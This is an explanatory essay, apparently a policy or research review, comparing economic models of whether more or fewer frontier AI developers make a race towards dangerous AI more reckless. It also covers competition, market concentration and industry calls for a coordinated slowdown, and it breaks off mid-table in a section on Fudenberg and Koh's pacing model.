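Suppose that two firms each have an 80 percent chance of building a safe AI if they win. A shortcut would lower one firm's chance to 76 percent, a relative fall of 5 percent, but raise its chance of winning from 50 to 54 percent, a relative rise of 8 percent. The ratio of the fall to the rise is about 0.6. If the firm gets nothing from a rival's safe AI, it gains from the shortcut as long as this ratio is below 1, so it should take it. If it gets half as much from a rival's safe AI as from its own, the ratio would have to be below 0.5, so it should refuse.

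A player facing a reckless rival does not always gain by speeding up. The post considers a rival that takes far greater risks, and a player that could gradually copy it until the two were equally fast and equally unsafe. A commenter corrected the algebra, and the post's author agreed. If the player values a safe AI equally whoever builds it, it gains from starting to copy the rival only if its present chance of winning is below 25 percent, regardless of exactly how reckless the rival is.

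There are good replies to the critique. The post acknowledges that uncertainty about capabilities can itself smooth out a cut-off. In the no-information case above, a small cut in safety only slightly raises the chance of winning, yet five teams are still more dangerous than two. Another commenter pointed out that gradual rewards can also create pressure. If developers receive money and power in proportion to their capability over hundreds of rounds, each round rewards going a little faster. Gan's contest is also smooth, and in its baseline labs race harder when there are more of them.

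The small example from earlier has a smooth contest, so we can use it to see how much each assumption matters. The table shows the risk of catastrophe, without discounting, when we change one assumption at a time.

| Version of the example | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 20% | 29% |
| Speed is more decisive | 50% | 62% |
| Losers get half the prize after a safe win | 11% | 17% |
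| Firms split a fixed pool, and safety depends on the amount spent | 20% | 71% |

In the second row, doubling a firm's speed multiplies its odds against each rival by 16 instead of 2. This brings the contest closer to a sharp cut-off and more than doubles the danger, whether there are two firms or five. In the smooth version, the risk never exceeds 33 percent however many firms join, whereas the no-information risk in the model of Armstrong and his co-authors approaches 100 percent if enmity is above zero. A sharp cut-off therefore makes the race much more dangerous, but adding firms increases the danger even without one.

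### How much depends on a single winner

When losers get half the prize after a safe win, the risk falls by almost half. One commenter on the forum post pointed out that this is probably closer to the AI industry, where a developer can capture a lot of value without being first to market.

But each additional winner is also another source of danger. In both papers' basic models, the race ends with one AI, whereas in practice the developers in second and third place release theirs too. Gan finds that if each lab carries a fixed hazard, total risk can rise as more labs join, even if each lab slows down.

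### How much depends on a fixed pool

The largest change in the table comes from assuming a fixed pool of resources. Suppose the industry has 20 units, and each unit that the winner spends on safety lowers the risk by ten percentage points. Two firms with 10 units each put 2 into speed and 8 into safety, which leaves a risk of 20 percent. Five firms have only 4 units each. They put 29 percent of that into speed and have fewer than 3 units left for safety, so the risk is 71 percent. If the three additional firms had each brought their own 10 units, the risk would have been 29 percent. Only 9 of the 51 points of added risk therefore come from the shift towards speed, and the rest come from each firm having fewer resources.

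The assumption of a fixed pool fits mergers and break-ups reasonably well, because a merger combines what two developers already have and a break-up divides it. It fits a newcomer with fresh capital less well, although chips and skilled researchers may be scarce enough in the short run that the newcomer takes some from its rivals. Over longer periods the pool grows quickly. Gan assumes that each lab's compute doubles every six months, which would multiply it by eight during an 18-month race. On this model, the case for allowing mergers is therefore stronger than the case for keeping newcomers out.

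Developers also use compute to serve customers, and Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines what happens if a regulator makes them move some of that compute to safety research. In the baseline, this shift, made mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is lower to begin with. This comes within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. Greater safety therefore does not necessarily require slower AI development.

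However, racing labs may undo part of the gain. In Gan's other paper, raising the safety share of three racing labs from 5 to 25 percent of compute leads them to increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves no compute for customers. The risk still falls from 75 to 54 percent.

In each version of the example, five firms are more dangerous than two. The direction of the effect is uncertain, though, because Polborn's 2025 model implies that rivals beyond the second make a race less reckless. Both papers behind the view also have firms choose only once, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, so no firm can slow down in response to a rival slowing down.

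### Experiments on the number of competitors

Experiments have so far done little to settle whether more developers make the race more dangerous. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people choose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but carried a risk that the winner would lose everything. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. This is consistent with rivals putting pressure on one another, but every race had two players, so the experiment could not test the effect of adding a third.

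In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the same game with up to five language models as players. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern varied by model. Some of the models could reproduce the rules but made errors in tracking the state of the race or calculating their expected payoffs, so their choices are weak evidence about how companies would behave.

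## The view that two rivals are enough to make a race reckless

Each added developer usually increases the danger in the previous section's models, but in Polborn's model most of the danger comes with the second developer, and later arrivals can make everyone more careful. The models differ in their assumptions about whose technology can cause a catastrophe and what a developer gives up by being careful.

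### One critical level for everyone

Polborn begins with the atomic bomb. In 1942, physicists in the American and German programmes worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end all life. Whether such a reaction was possible did not depend on who built the bomb.

In the model, each of N players chooses x, how loosely to restrict its own technology. For AI, x could be how much a system is allowed to do without human approval. If any player's x exceeds a critical level, which nobody knows, a catastrophe strikes them all. The risk therefore depends only on the loosest choice, and two players at the same level create no more danger than one.

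Economists call this a weakest-link rule. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared ways individual contributions can combine into a public good, a benefit that everyone shares. He found that people undersupply the good much less when the smallest contribution decides the total than when contributions add up, because anyone who skimps spoils the result for everyone and cannot leave the work to others. On this reasoning alone, developers should be fairly careful.

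Competition for a prize weakens that result. If no catastrophe happens, each player's chance of winning in Polborn's model follows the Tullock form from the first section, where x is effort and α measures how decisive effort is. Each player's payoff is π for winning, 0 for losing and −1 if there is a catastrophe.

If one player has looser restrictions than another, the stricter player can loosen its own to match without adding any risk, and doing so makes it more likely to win. In equilibrium, all players therefore have the same level of restrictions.

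### The pressure to loosen restraint

At that common level, suppose one player considers loosening its restrictions by a further 1 percent.

- Its chance of winning rises by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points, and winning is worth π.
- Everyone's chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls by ε percent. In a catastrophe the player loses 1 plus its expected prize of π/N.

The player stops loosening when the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain:

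α × (N − 1)π / (N(N + π)) ≤ ε.

The fraction is the pressure to loosen restraint. It is zero for a lone developer, which wins the prize anyway.

The table shows the pressure for a small and a large prize, and the resulting risk of catastrophe when α is 1 and the risk rises in proportion to x. In that case, ε equals the risk divided by one minus the risk.

| Players | Pressure, π = 0.1 | Risk | Pressure, π = 10 | Risk |
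|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.024 | 2.3% | 0.417 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.022 | 2.1% | 0.513 | 34% |
| 5 | 0.016 | 1.5% | 0.533 | 35% |

With more rivals, a small loosening is less likely to decide who wins. A 1 percent loosening adds 0.25 percentage points to a player's chance of winning against one rival, but only 0.16 points against four. When the prize is small, each player loses about as much in a catastrophe with five players (1.02) as with two (1.05). In this case, players are more careful when they have more rivals, because they gain less from loosening and would lose about as much in a catastrophe.

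When the prize is 10, most of what a player would lose in a catastrophe is the expected prize. That loss falls from 6 with two players to 3 with five. The drop outweighs the weaker temptation, so players become less careful.

Two players are more reckless than three only if π is below 1. Recklessness peaks at three players if π is between 1 and 5, and at four if π is between 5 and 11. Five players are more reckless than two if π exceeds 3.

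Polborn considers π < 1 a mild assumption. At π = 1, a player would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and a coin toss between winning and catastrophe, and hardly anyone would accept that bet with their own life. A company that counts only its own finances might accept it, because it can lose no more than it has, while the prize could be several times larger. In Gan's baseline, the winner's extra sum is three times what each surviving lab keeps, which corresponds to a π of 3. Five developers would then be exactly as reckless as two. The effect of extra rivals therefore depends partly on whether the people in charge weigh their own lives or only the value of the company.

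### The most reckless player decides

Players may value the prize differently. The one with the highest π has the most to gain from being less careful, so it determines how careful an equilibrium can be, and the others follow. In the example, two players with a π of 0.1 would accept a risk of 2.3 percent. If one of them had a π of 1 instead, both would end up at 14 percent. The cautious player could stay at its old level, but it would give up much of its chance of winning and the risk would still be 14 percent.

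This makes the table less reassuring, because every new rival in it values the prize as much as the existing players do. A newcomer may make the race safer if it is no keener to win than the existing developers, but a much keener one makes the race more dangerous. For example, if a third player with a π of 1 joined two players with a π of 0.1, the risk would rise from 2.3 to 14 percent.

### Why a small prize can be enough

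The risk is much higher when the strongest technology is very likely to win. For two players with a π of 0.1, it is 2.3 percent when α is 1, 6.7 percent when α is 3 and 42 percent when α is 30. In the last case each player expects to lose 0.39, whereas each would expect to gain 0.05 if both kept the risk close to zero.

Polborn proves that for any positive prize, a decisive enough contest leads every player to drop all restrictions. If dropping them all brought a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, two players with a prize (π) of 0.1 would do it once the contest's decisiveness (α) exceeded 42. At α = 42, a technology with restrictions 1 percent looser than its rival's wins 60 percent of the time.

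The pressure formula accounts only for small steps, and in a decisive contest a player may gain from a larger one. With five players and α at 30, the formula gives a risk of 32 percent. But a player that loosened its restrictions enough to raise the risk to 33 percent would increase its chance of winning from 20 to 39 percent, which outweighs the added danger. Once we allow for such jumps, the lowest risk in any equilibrium is 38 percent. That is still below the 42 percent for two players, but the extra rivals reduce the risk by less than half as much as the formula implies.

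All these figures are for the most careful equilibrium. Dropping every restriction is always an equilibrium too, because a player that tightens its restrictions alone is less likely to win and does nothing to reduce the risk. Polborn relies on Hirshleifer's argument that players in weakest-link games naturally settle on the best equilibrium. The experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) strongly supported the theory when people moved in turn, but when they chose at the same time, they made only partial progress towards the best outcome. Those experiments also involved public goods and left out the competition for a prize that makes restraint harder here.

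In the main model, restraint has no direct cost or saving. If a stronger technology is more expensive to develop, the expense can discourage players from pushing the technology to its limit for a tiny prize, and players with much less to gain may stay behind the others. Frontier AI is expensive to develop, so the most extreme result probably overstates the danger when the prize is small.

### When the catastrophe drops out of the decision

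Players in Polborn's model always give some weight to the loss from a catastrophe. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) presents a two-player model of preemption in which that loss has no effect on the decision to move first.

Two countries compete to deploy AGI. The leader deploys first and pays a cost I. With probability q the AGI is safe and creates a value V, of which the follower receives a share S. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each country D. Their expected payoffs are

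leader: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

follower: SqV − (1 − q)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − q)D, is the same in both lines, so the gain from leading instead of following is (1 − 2S)qV − I, which does not depend on D.

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, D is 500, q is 80 percent and the follower gets nothing. The leader expects to lose 30 and the follower expects to lose 100, so each country would rather lead. If D doubles to 1,000, the expected losses become 130 and 200, and leading is still better by 70.

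In this example, each country wants to deploy before its rival once V exceeds 12.5, although a leader expects a net gain only if V exceeds 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A planner who counted both countries' losses would wait until V exceeded 262.5. D would drop out of any player's comparison with any rival, however many players there were, so two are enough to produce this result.

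However, the comparison assumes that if one country waits, the other deploys. If neither deploys, neither loses anything, so a country that trusts its rival to wait should wait too rather than accept an expected loss of 30. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985), whose model has no catastrophe, showed that two firms can both adopt late in equilibrium if the gain from moving first is small enough.

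In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) apply similar reasoning to two countries that can each keep to a baseline pace or accelerate. If its rival accelerates, a country faces the shared danger either way, so it does better to accelerate too. If its rival keeps to the baseline, a country creates the danger by accelerating. Mutual restraint is then also an equilibrium if the shared danger outweighs the expected gain from getting ahead.

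*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, calculates that if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 10 percent. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a state that considers a catastrophe bad enough does best to pause even while its rival races. The risk of a shared catastrophe therefore doesn't make a race inevitable, though it can fail to deter a player that already expects its rival to race.

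### What symmetry and a fixed rate of learning leave out

D drops out of the comparison between leading and following only if AGI is equally safe whoever deploys it. Tan also considers a player that believes its own system is safer. If it puts its own q at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent, leading is better than following by 120 instead of 70, and by 170 if D doubles. Such a player has more reason to hurry the more it fears a catastrophe. Both players can believe they are the safer one, so both may speed up.

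But by the same arithmetic, a player that knows it is less safe than its rival has a reason to wait. If its q is 70 percent and its rival's is 80 percent, leading is better by only 10 when D is 500, and following is better by 40 when D is 1,000. An independent assessment of whose system is safer could therefore slow down one side. This effect cannot appear in a model with identical players. If the players differed only in D, the difference would not matter, because each player's loss is the same whether it leads or follows.

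The model also fixes how fast safety improves. The probability that AGI is safe is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time before deployment and λ is the rate of learning about safety. With λ at 0.2 a year, the probability reaches 80 percent after eight years. Players can raise this probability only by waiting. If they could double λ by spending more on safety research, the probability would be 96 percent at the same date, and the leader in the example would expect to gain 66, before the cost of the research, instead of losing 30. Tan acknowledges this limitation and suggests letting each player choose its investment in safety.

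Other research on preemption partly supports the view that two competitors are enough. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's *Competition, timing of entry and welfare in a preemption game* (2013) studied firms choosing when to enter a new market and found that having more than two competitors did not make the first entry any earlier. Their *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (2014) found that intense racing among later investors can weaken the incentive to be first, since rivals soon follow. Neither paper models a catastrophe, so they support the view about timing but not about recklessness.

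### Which assumptions fit frontier developers

| | More developers add danger | Two rivals are enough (Polborn) |
|---|---|---|
| Products | One winning AI | Every player has a product |
| Source of danger | The winner's lack of safety | The least restrained product |
| Cost of caution | Safety uses resources that could buy speed | A weaker product, but no direct expense |

Frontier developers sell competing models at the same time, and an accident with any of these models could harm everyone. Polborn's assumptions fit better on both points, unless the first AGI ends the race by preventing or overtaking all others.

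It is less clear that all developers share one critical level. They use similar methods, so a flaw in them could affect every developer, but a security failure or a mistake in one training run may affect only one. If each product had its own independent critical level, players would choose the same restraint as before, since loosening would reduce the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by the same percentage. But each product would be a separate source of danger. With a π of 0.1, the total risk would be 4.6 percent for two players and 7.5 percent for five, so extra rivals would raise the total risk, the reverse of Polborn's result.

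Precautions differ in what they require a developer to give up. Requiring human approval for an AI's actions takes little money but makes the product less useful. Safety research and testing need compute and skilled staff, so the assumption that safety competes with speed for resources fits them better.

The table compares the effects of merging five firms into two under each set of assumptions. The first two rows use the example from the previous section, and the others use Polborn's model with α = 1.

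| Assumptions | Five firms | Two firms |
|---|---|---|
| One winner, fixed pool of resources | 71% | 20% |
| One winner, same resources per firm | 29% | 20% |
| Shared critical level, π = 0.1 | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Shared critical level, π = 10 | 35% | 29% |
| Separate critical levels, π = 0.1 | 7.5% | 4.6% |
| Separate critical levels, π = 10 | 88% | 50% |

The sizes of the risks depend on invented numbers, so only the direction of change matters. A merger makes the race more dangerous only when all products share a critical level and the prize is small compared with the loss. A merger might also change π, because a larger company has more to lose.

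In the rows based on Polborn's model, two firms face much, and often most, of the danger that five do. A merger that left a single firm would eliminate the pressure, but only because a lone developer in this model gains nothing from a stronger product. A real monopolist could still earn more by selling a more capable AI, so it would have some reason to loosen its restrictions.

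## The view that competition protects the public and concentration is the larger danger

The race models in the last two sections leave out prices, product quality, and what a developer could do with its power once it had no rivals. Defenders of competition think these matter most. In their view, customers who can choose between developers get cheaper and better AI and can leave a careless developer, whereas a single dominant developer would be accountable to nobody.

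### What rivals do for customers

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe how quickly rivals changed the market. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a large technical lead in September 2023, but by November 2024, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4 in a popular ranking based on users' votes. In less than 20 months, OpenAI cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent and more than tripled its model's speed. Many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

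Foreign developers add to this pressure. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that the model beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind coding tests at roughly 40 percent lower cost.

Safety can be part of the quality that customers pay for. Suppose an AI agent sometimes deletes its users' files, which costs the average customer $6 a year, and a safeguard against this costs the developer $4 per customer. Customers would pay up to $6 more for an agent with the safeguard, so a developer can add it, raise its price by $5, and leave both sides better off. A monopolist might add the safeguard too, for the same reason. Competition matters most when a developer lets its standards slip, because customers can then switch to a rival.

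Suppose a different safeguard also costs 4 per customer and makes the agent harder to use for attacks on other people's computers. It saves the customer 1 and outsiders 20. Customers would pay only 1 more for it, so a developer that adds it loses 3 per customer. If competition has pushed prices down to cost, the developer can't absorb that loss for long. A monopolist could afford the loss but would have no commercial reason to accept it.

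A catastrophe would harm customers as well as outsiders, but that risk hardly affects what they buy. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would fall by one percentage point if 100 million customers switched to a safer developer, and each switch contributed equally. One customer's switch would lower the chance by only one in ten billion. A person who would pay $100,000 to have everyone switch should pay about a tenth of a cent to switch alone. Governments and large companies buy enough to have more influence, but each would still bear the whole cost of its own switch and get only part of the benefit.

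Customers also need to know which product is dangerous. They can compare prices and speed in an afternoon, but may learn of a rare fault only after an accident. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, which EconoTimes republished from The Conversation, points out that pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max. Competition therefore protects customers well against frequent faults that they notice and suffer themselves, but does little to protect them against a catastrophe that nobody has seen before.

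### How one developer could pull ahead

Korinek and Vipra don't expect fierce competition to last on its own. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, while each additional use of it costs little, so a developer's average cost falls as it gains customers. The same model can also write code, plan a holiday and answer medical questions, which gives large developers an advantage over specialised ones.

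Spending on computing power for leading models had been roughly tripling each year. Suppose that all developers together earn $10 billion a year after running costs, and that staying at the frontier costs each of them $2 billion. The market can then support five developers. If those earnings double while the cost of staying at the frontier triples, the market can support only three. Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

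They also warn that the market could tip, meaning that one firm or a few could come to dominate after years of losses drive the others out. This happened in many digital platform markets. ChatGPT users gain little directly from one another, unlike users of a social network, but AI models improve with data from their users, and people tend to keep using the product they know. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, together took 69 percent of spending on generative AI.

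On the other hand, additional data may help a developer less the more it already has, which would let rivals catch up. Elon Musk's xAI reached third place in the ranking within 17 months of its founding, so a newcomer with enough money could still compete.

Vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production, could make it harder for new companies to enter the market. Google designs its own AI chips, trains its own models and builds them into Gmail. A company that sells computing power and also develops models could refuse to supply rival developers or charge them more. However, Korinek and Vipra note that integration can also lower prices, because customers no longer pay a separate profit margin at each stage.

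The most distinctive force in AI is what they call an intelligence feedback loop. A lab can use its best model to write code and do research, so a better model helps it build the next one sooner. Suppose two labs follow the same path six months apart. Their first new generation of models takes 12 months, and each generation makes research 20 percent faster. The six-month gap is half a generation at first, but the fifth generation takes less than six months, so by then the same gap is more than a whole generation.

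The loop widens the gap only if progress does not become harder too quickly. If each generation were also 20 percent harder to build, the two effects would cancel out and the second lab would stay half a generation behind. The second lab could catch up by copying the leader's methods or using the leader's models for its own research. Korinek and Vipra therefore suggest making leading labs share research results and promptly give outsiders access to their best tools.

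If AI could do any mental work that people can, the market for AI could become most of the economy. Korinek and Vipra expect that a concentrated market would then give the companies controlling it unprecedented economic and political power. Some developers share this worry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in a few AI companies (Fortune, 2026).

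### Releasing now or testing first

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can make firms release AI too early, but can also make them wait longer than would be best for them jointly.

The model has two firms and two periods. Each firm has a new product that may be unsafe, and the firm can either release it immediately or spend the first period testing it.

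- A safe product earns a profit of 1 in each period if the firm has the market to itself. If both firms sell, they share the market.
- An unsafe product does its harm in the period of release. The firm pays L if it has the market to itself, or half of L if both firms have released. It then withdraws the product.
- A test never raises a false alarm, but it may miss an unsafe product.
- If one firm releases early and its product is safe, it keeps more than half of the market when the other firm joins in the second period.
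- The firms' risks are correlated, because they build their AI in similar ways. One firm's early release therefore tells the other something about its own product.

The table shows one firm's expected profit in four cases. In each case, L is 1, the two periods count equally, an early mover keeps 80 percent of the market, and either both products are safe or neither is.

| Chance that the products are unsafe | Chance that a test detects this | Both release early | Both wait | Releases while rival waits | Waits while rival releases |
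|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 95% | 0.175 | 0.198 | 0.260 | 0.090 |
| 60% | 95% | 0.100 | 0.171 | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| 65% | 70% | 0.025 | 0.009 | −0.020 | 0.070 |
| 75% | 95% | −0.125 | 0.088 | −0.300 | 0.050 |

When the danger is 55 percent, each firm does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release early, although each would earn more if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this premature deployment a race to the bottom.

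At 60 percent there are two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which both release. If its rival waits, a firm earns 0.171 by waiting and 0.120 by releasing. If its rival releases, it earns 0.100 by releasing and 0.080 by waiting. A firm may therefore release early simply because it expects its rival to, an outcome Choi and colleagues attribute to fear of missing out. A firm's expected loss in the first period is smaller when both release than when it releases alone, because the two firms share the market and therefore the loss.

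In the case with a danger of 65 percent and a weaker test, each firm would rather let the other release first. A firm that waits learns from its rival's release whether its own product is safe, and expects to earn 0.070. Both therefore wait, even though an early release by either would raise their combined profit from about 0.02 to 0.05. At 75 percent, the danger is so high that waiting is best for each firm and for the two together, so competition makes no difference.

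Choi and colleagues find the same order more generally. With an early mover keeping 80 percent of the market, premature deployment can occur when the danger is between 50 and 62 percent, and too little early entry when it is between 62 and 73 percent. Above that, competition makes no difference. Whether either problem occurs within its range depends on test quality and how closely the risks are correlated. The ranges also assume that firms choose the better equilibrium when there are two. Without that assumption, fear of missing out can cause premature deployment between 62 and 73 percent too.

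These dangers are so high only because the firm's loss, L, is so low. If L were nine times a period's profit instead of equal to it, an immediate release would stop being profitable once the danger passed 10 percent.

### Correlation and better tests

Correlated risks can make premature deployment more likely. A head start is valuable only if the rival's product also turns out to be safe, since otherwise there is no rival left to be ahead of. If tests are perfect, the expected gain from releasing first is

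(k − ½) × (chance that both products are safe),

where k is the early mover's share of the market. Suppose k is 80 percent and each product has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe. Both are safe 20 percent of the time if the risks are independent, and 45 percent of the time if the products always share the same fate. The gain is 0.06 in the first case and 0.135 in the second. A firm that releases alone expects to lose 0.10 in the first period, so with independent risks it would wait if its rival did, but with fully shared risks it would not.

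When the danger is higher, correlation can have the opposite effect, because a firm learns more from its rival's release and has more reason to wait for it.

Better tests don't always reduce premature deployment. When the danger is 60 percent and risks are fully shared, both firms release early if the test detects between 58 and 82 percent of unsafe products, and this is also best for them jointly. If it detects between 82 and 86 percent, they would earn more together by waiting, but each still gains by releasing first. Above 86 percent, waiting becomes an equilibrium, but so does releasing early. Better testing can therefore fail to delay release unless the improvement is large enough, or unless something else persuades each firm that its rival will wait.

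In an extension of the model, Choi and colleagues also let competition lower prices. At the lower levels of danger, a small fall in profits then widens the range in which firms release too early. Customers can therefore gain from lower prices while facing a greater risk of an unsafe release.

### When private and public interests agree

A lone firm ignores both its customers' gains and the harm it does not pay for, so it may release too late or too early from society's point of view. If customers gain C for each 1 of profit and an unsafe product does total harm D, the two distortions cancel out when

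L = D / (1 + C).

If customers gain as much as the firm, C is 1, and the firm should pay for half of the harm because it receives half of the benefit. A firm that paid for all of the harm would release too late.

Two firms can still race when this condition holds. Society's gain from any outcome is then the firms' combined profit multiplied by 1 + C. With C at 1, society would gain 0.79 if both firms in the first row of the table waited, but it gains only 0.70 because both release early. If D is much larger than the condition allows, and the two periods count about equally, it is best for society that neither firm releases early, so too little early entry is a problem only for the firms.

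Choi and colleagues recommend reducing the early mover's advantage and encouraging more varied approaches to building AI. They favour public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and wider access to computing power for academic researchers. They would therefore address a harmful race by giving customers more choice rather than by reducing the number of developers, though they accept direct regulation where this is not enough.

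Several of the model's assumptions fit an ordinary accident better than a catastrophe. A firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period, and a rival with a safe product then gains the whole market. In the models of the previous sections, a catastrophe would destroy the rival too, and nobody could undo it. The paper also compares two competing firms with the same two firms acting together, so it doesn't show what a third developer would do.

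### The charge that a slowdown protects incumbents

People who worry about concentration are often suspicious when large companies ask for safety rules. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the leading developers to slow down together and let outside evaluators check on them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI responded favourably.

Critics from different political camps objected to the proposal. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, told the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". Sacks called the proposal a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to makers of patented drugs designing an approval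 process so expensive that cheaper copies never reach the market.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but also proposes a way to structure talks on safety. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) also supports regulation, but opposes letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

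Chinese analysts made a similar charge in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the leaders wanted to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies can absorb the cost of audits and safety tests more easily than newcomers can.

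Amodei had answered the same charge in an August post on X. He called it "a false choice" to say that AI must either spread widely or, through regulation, end up in the hands of a few companies and politicians. Many people, he wrote, see regulation as a limit on corporate power. He also said that the rules Anthropic supports apply only to the most advanced models and exempt companies below certain levels of revenue or training costs, as Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026) reported. California's SB 53, which Anthropic backed, applies to AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to 404 Media.

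Such thresholds partly answer the charge. Suppose an audit costs $20 million a year. That would be 40 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 million, but a $500 million threshold would exempt it. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would pay 0.1 percent, while a challenger with revenue of $600 million would pay about 3 percent. A threshold thus protects start-ups but helps companies that are close to challenging the leaders less.

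The patent-race models give a further reason for suspicion, because two rivals in those models earn more by slowing down together even though there is no danger. A joint slowdown would also be in developers' interest if the risk were real, so their support for one is weak evidence both for and against danger.

Whether a slowdown protects incumbents depends mainly on which developers it covers. If only the leaders slow down, others can catch up. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports a fear that a slowdown would instead consolidate the leaders' power just as others are trying to close the gap. That fear is more plausible if the slowdown comes with costly rules for challengers or limits on their access to chips. Amodei's September essay supported continued American controls on chip exports to China, which gives the fear some basis.

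### Weighing concentrated power against catastrophe

Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that competition and safety can conflict. They argue that if AI becomes dangerous enough, governments may have to sacrifice some competition to protect humanity from greater harm. But they do not model how much lost competition a given gain in safety would justify.

A simple calculation shows what such a model would need. Suppose a merger lowers the probability of catastrophe by a and raises the probability that one company gains lasting, unaccountable power by b. Ignoring the small chance of both, the merger reduces total expected harm if

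a × (harm from catastrophe) > b × (harm from unaccountable power).

In an example from an earlier section, where each firm kept the same resources, going from five firms to two lowered the risk of catastrophe from 29 to 20 percent. If a catastrophe is ten times as bad as unaccountable power, the change is worthwhile unless it raises the probability of such power by more than 90 percentage points. If the two are equally bad, an increase of 9 points cancels the benefit. People who agree about how developers behave can therefore still disagree about mergers if they differ on how bad it would be for one company to hold that much power.

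Sometimes concentration and the risk of catastrophe rise together. In Polborn's model, when all products share a critical level and the prize is small, merging five firms into two makes catastrophe more likely.

The calculation also treats the two dangers as separate, although one can cause the other. The power a sole winner expects is part of the prize, and in Polborn's model a larger prize makes developers more reckless. Limiting what the winner can do with its lead could therefore both make the race safer and protect the public from concentrated power.

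Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could require AI developers to serve similar customers on the same terms, as they do with electricity companies, so that a dominant developer could not favour its own products or shut other businesses out. This would make dominance less valuable without giving dangerous technology to more developers. Sharing research results or releasing models openly would also weaken a leader, but Korinek and Vipra warn that open release would no longer be feasible if the models posed severe risks.

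## The view that rival developers can restrain themselves

In most of the race models so far, developers cannot respond to each other's restraint. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can, and they sometimes keep development to a safe pace without a government or contract requiring it, even though they care only about their own profits.

### Speed, safety and profit

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Its capability, A, is the total of its past speeds, so a firm at full speed adds one unit of capability a year. A safety threshold, the highest capability that carries no danger, rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, that neither firm can change.

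The danger depends on D, the distance of the more capable firm above the threshold:

hazard rate = 0 if D ≤ 0, and λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0.

Here λ₀ is a jump in danger when the leader crosses the threshold, and φ(D) is any further danger that builds up as it moves ahead. A catastrophe ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, firm i earns profit at the rate

e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ),

where Aⱼ is its rival's capability. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, so β measures business stealing. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit when they advance together.

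If a firm pauses above the threshold, its existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up. In this model, pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed g.

### When two tied firms prefer pacing

Suppose both firms stand exactly at the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant λ. With a discount rate of r, the two courses are worth the following multiples of a firm's starting yearly profit:

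both race: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β)).

Pacing is worth more if λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth the firms give up by slowing down together.

If g is 0.5, α − β is 0.1 and r is 0.12, that dividing line is a hazard of 0.05 a year, and pacing is worth about 14.3. If the hazard is 0.03, racing is worth 20, so both firms would rather race, even though the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 26 percent. If the hazard is 0.10, racing is worth only 8.3, so both would rather pace.

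### Three regions

Two firms that both prefer pacing may still end up racing, so Fudenberg and Koh find two cut-offs. The middle column of the table uses α = 0.3 and β = 0.2.

| Hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.05 | Racing only |
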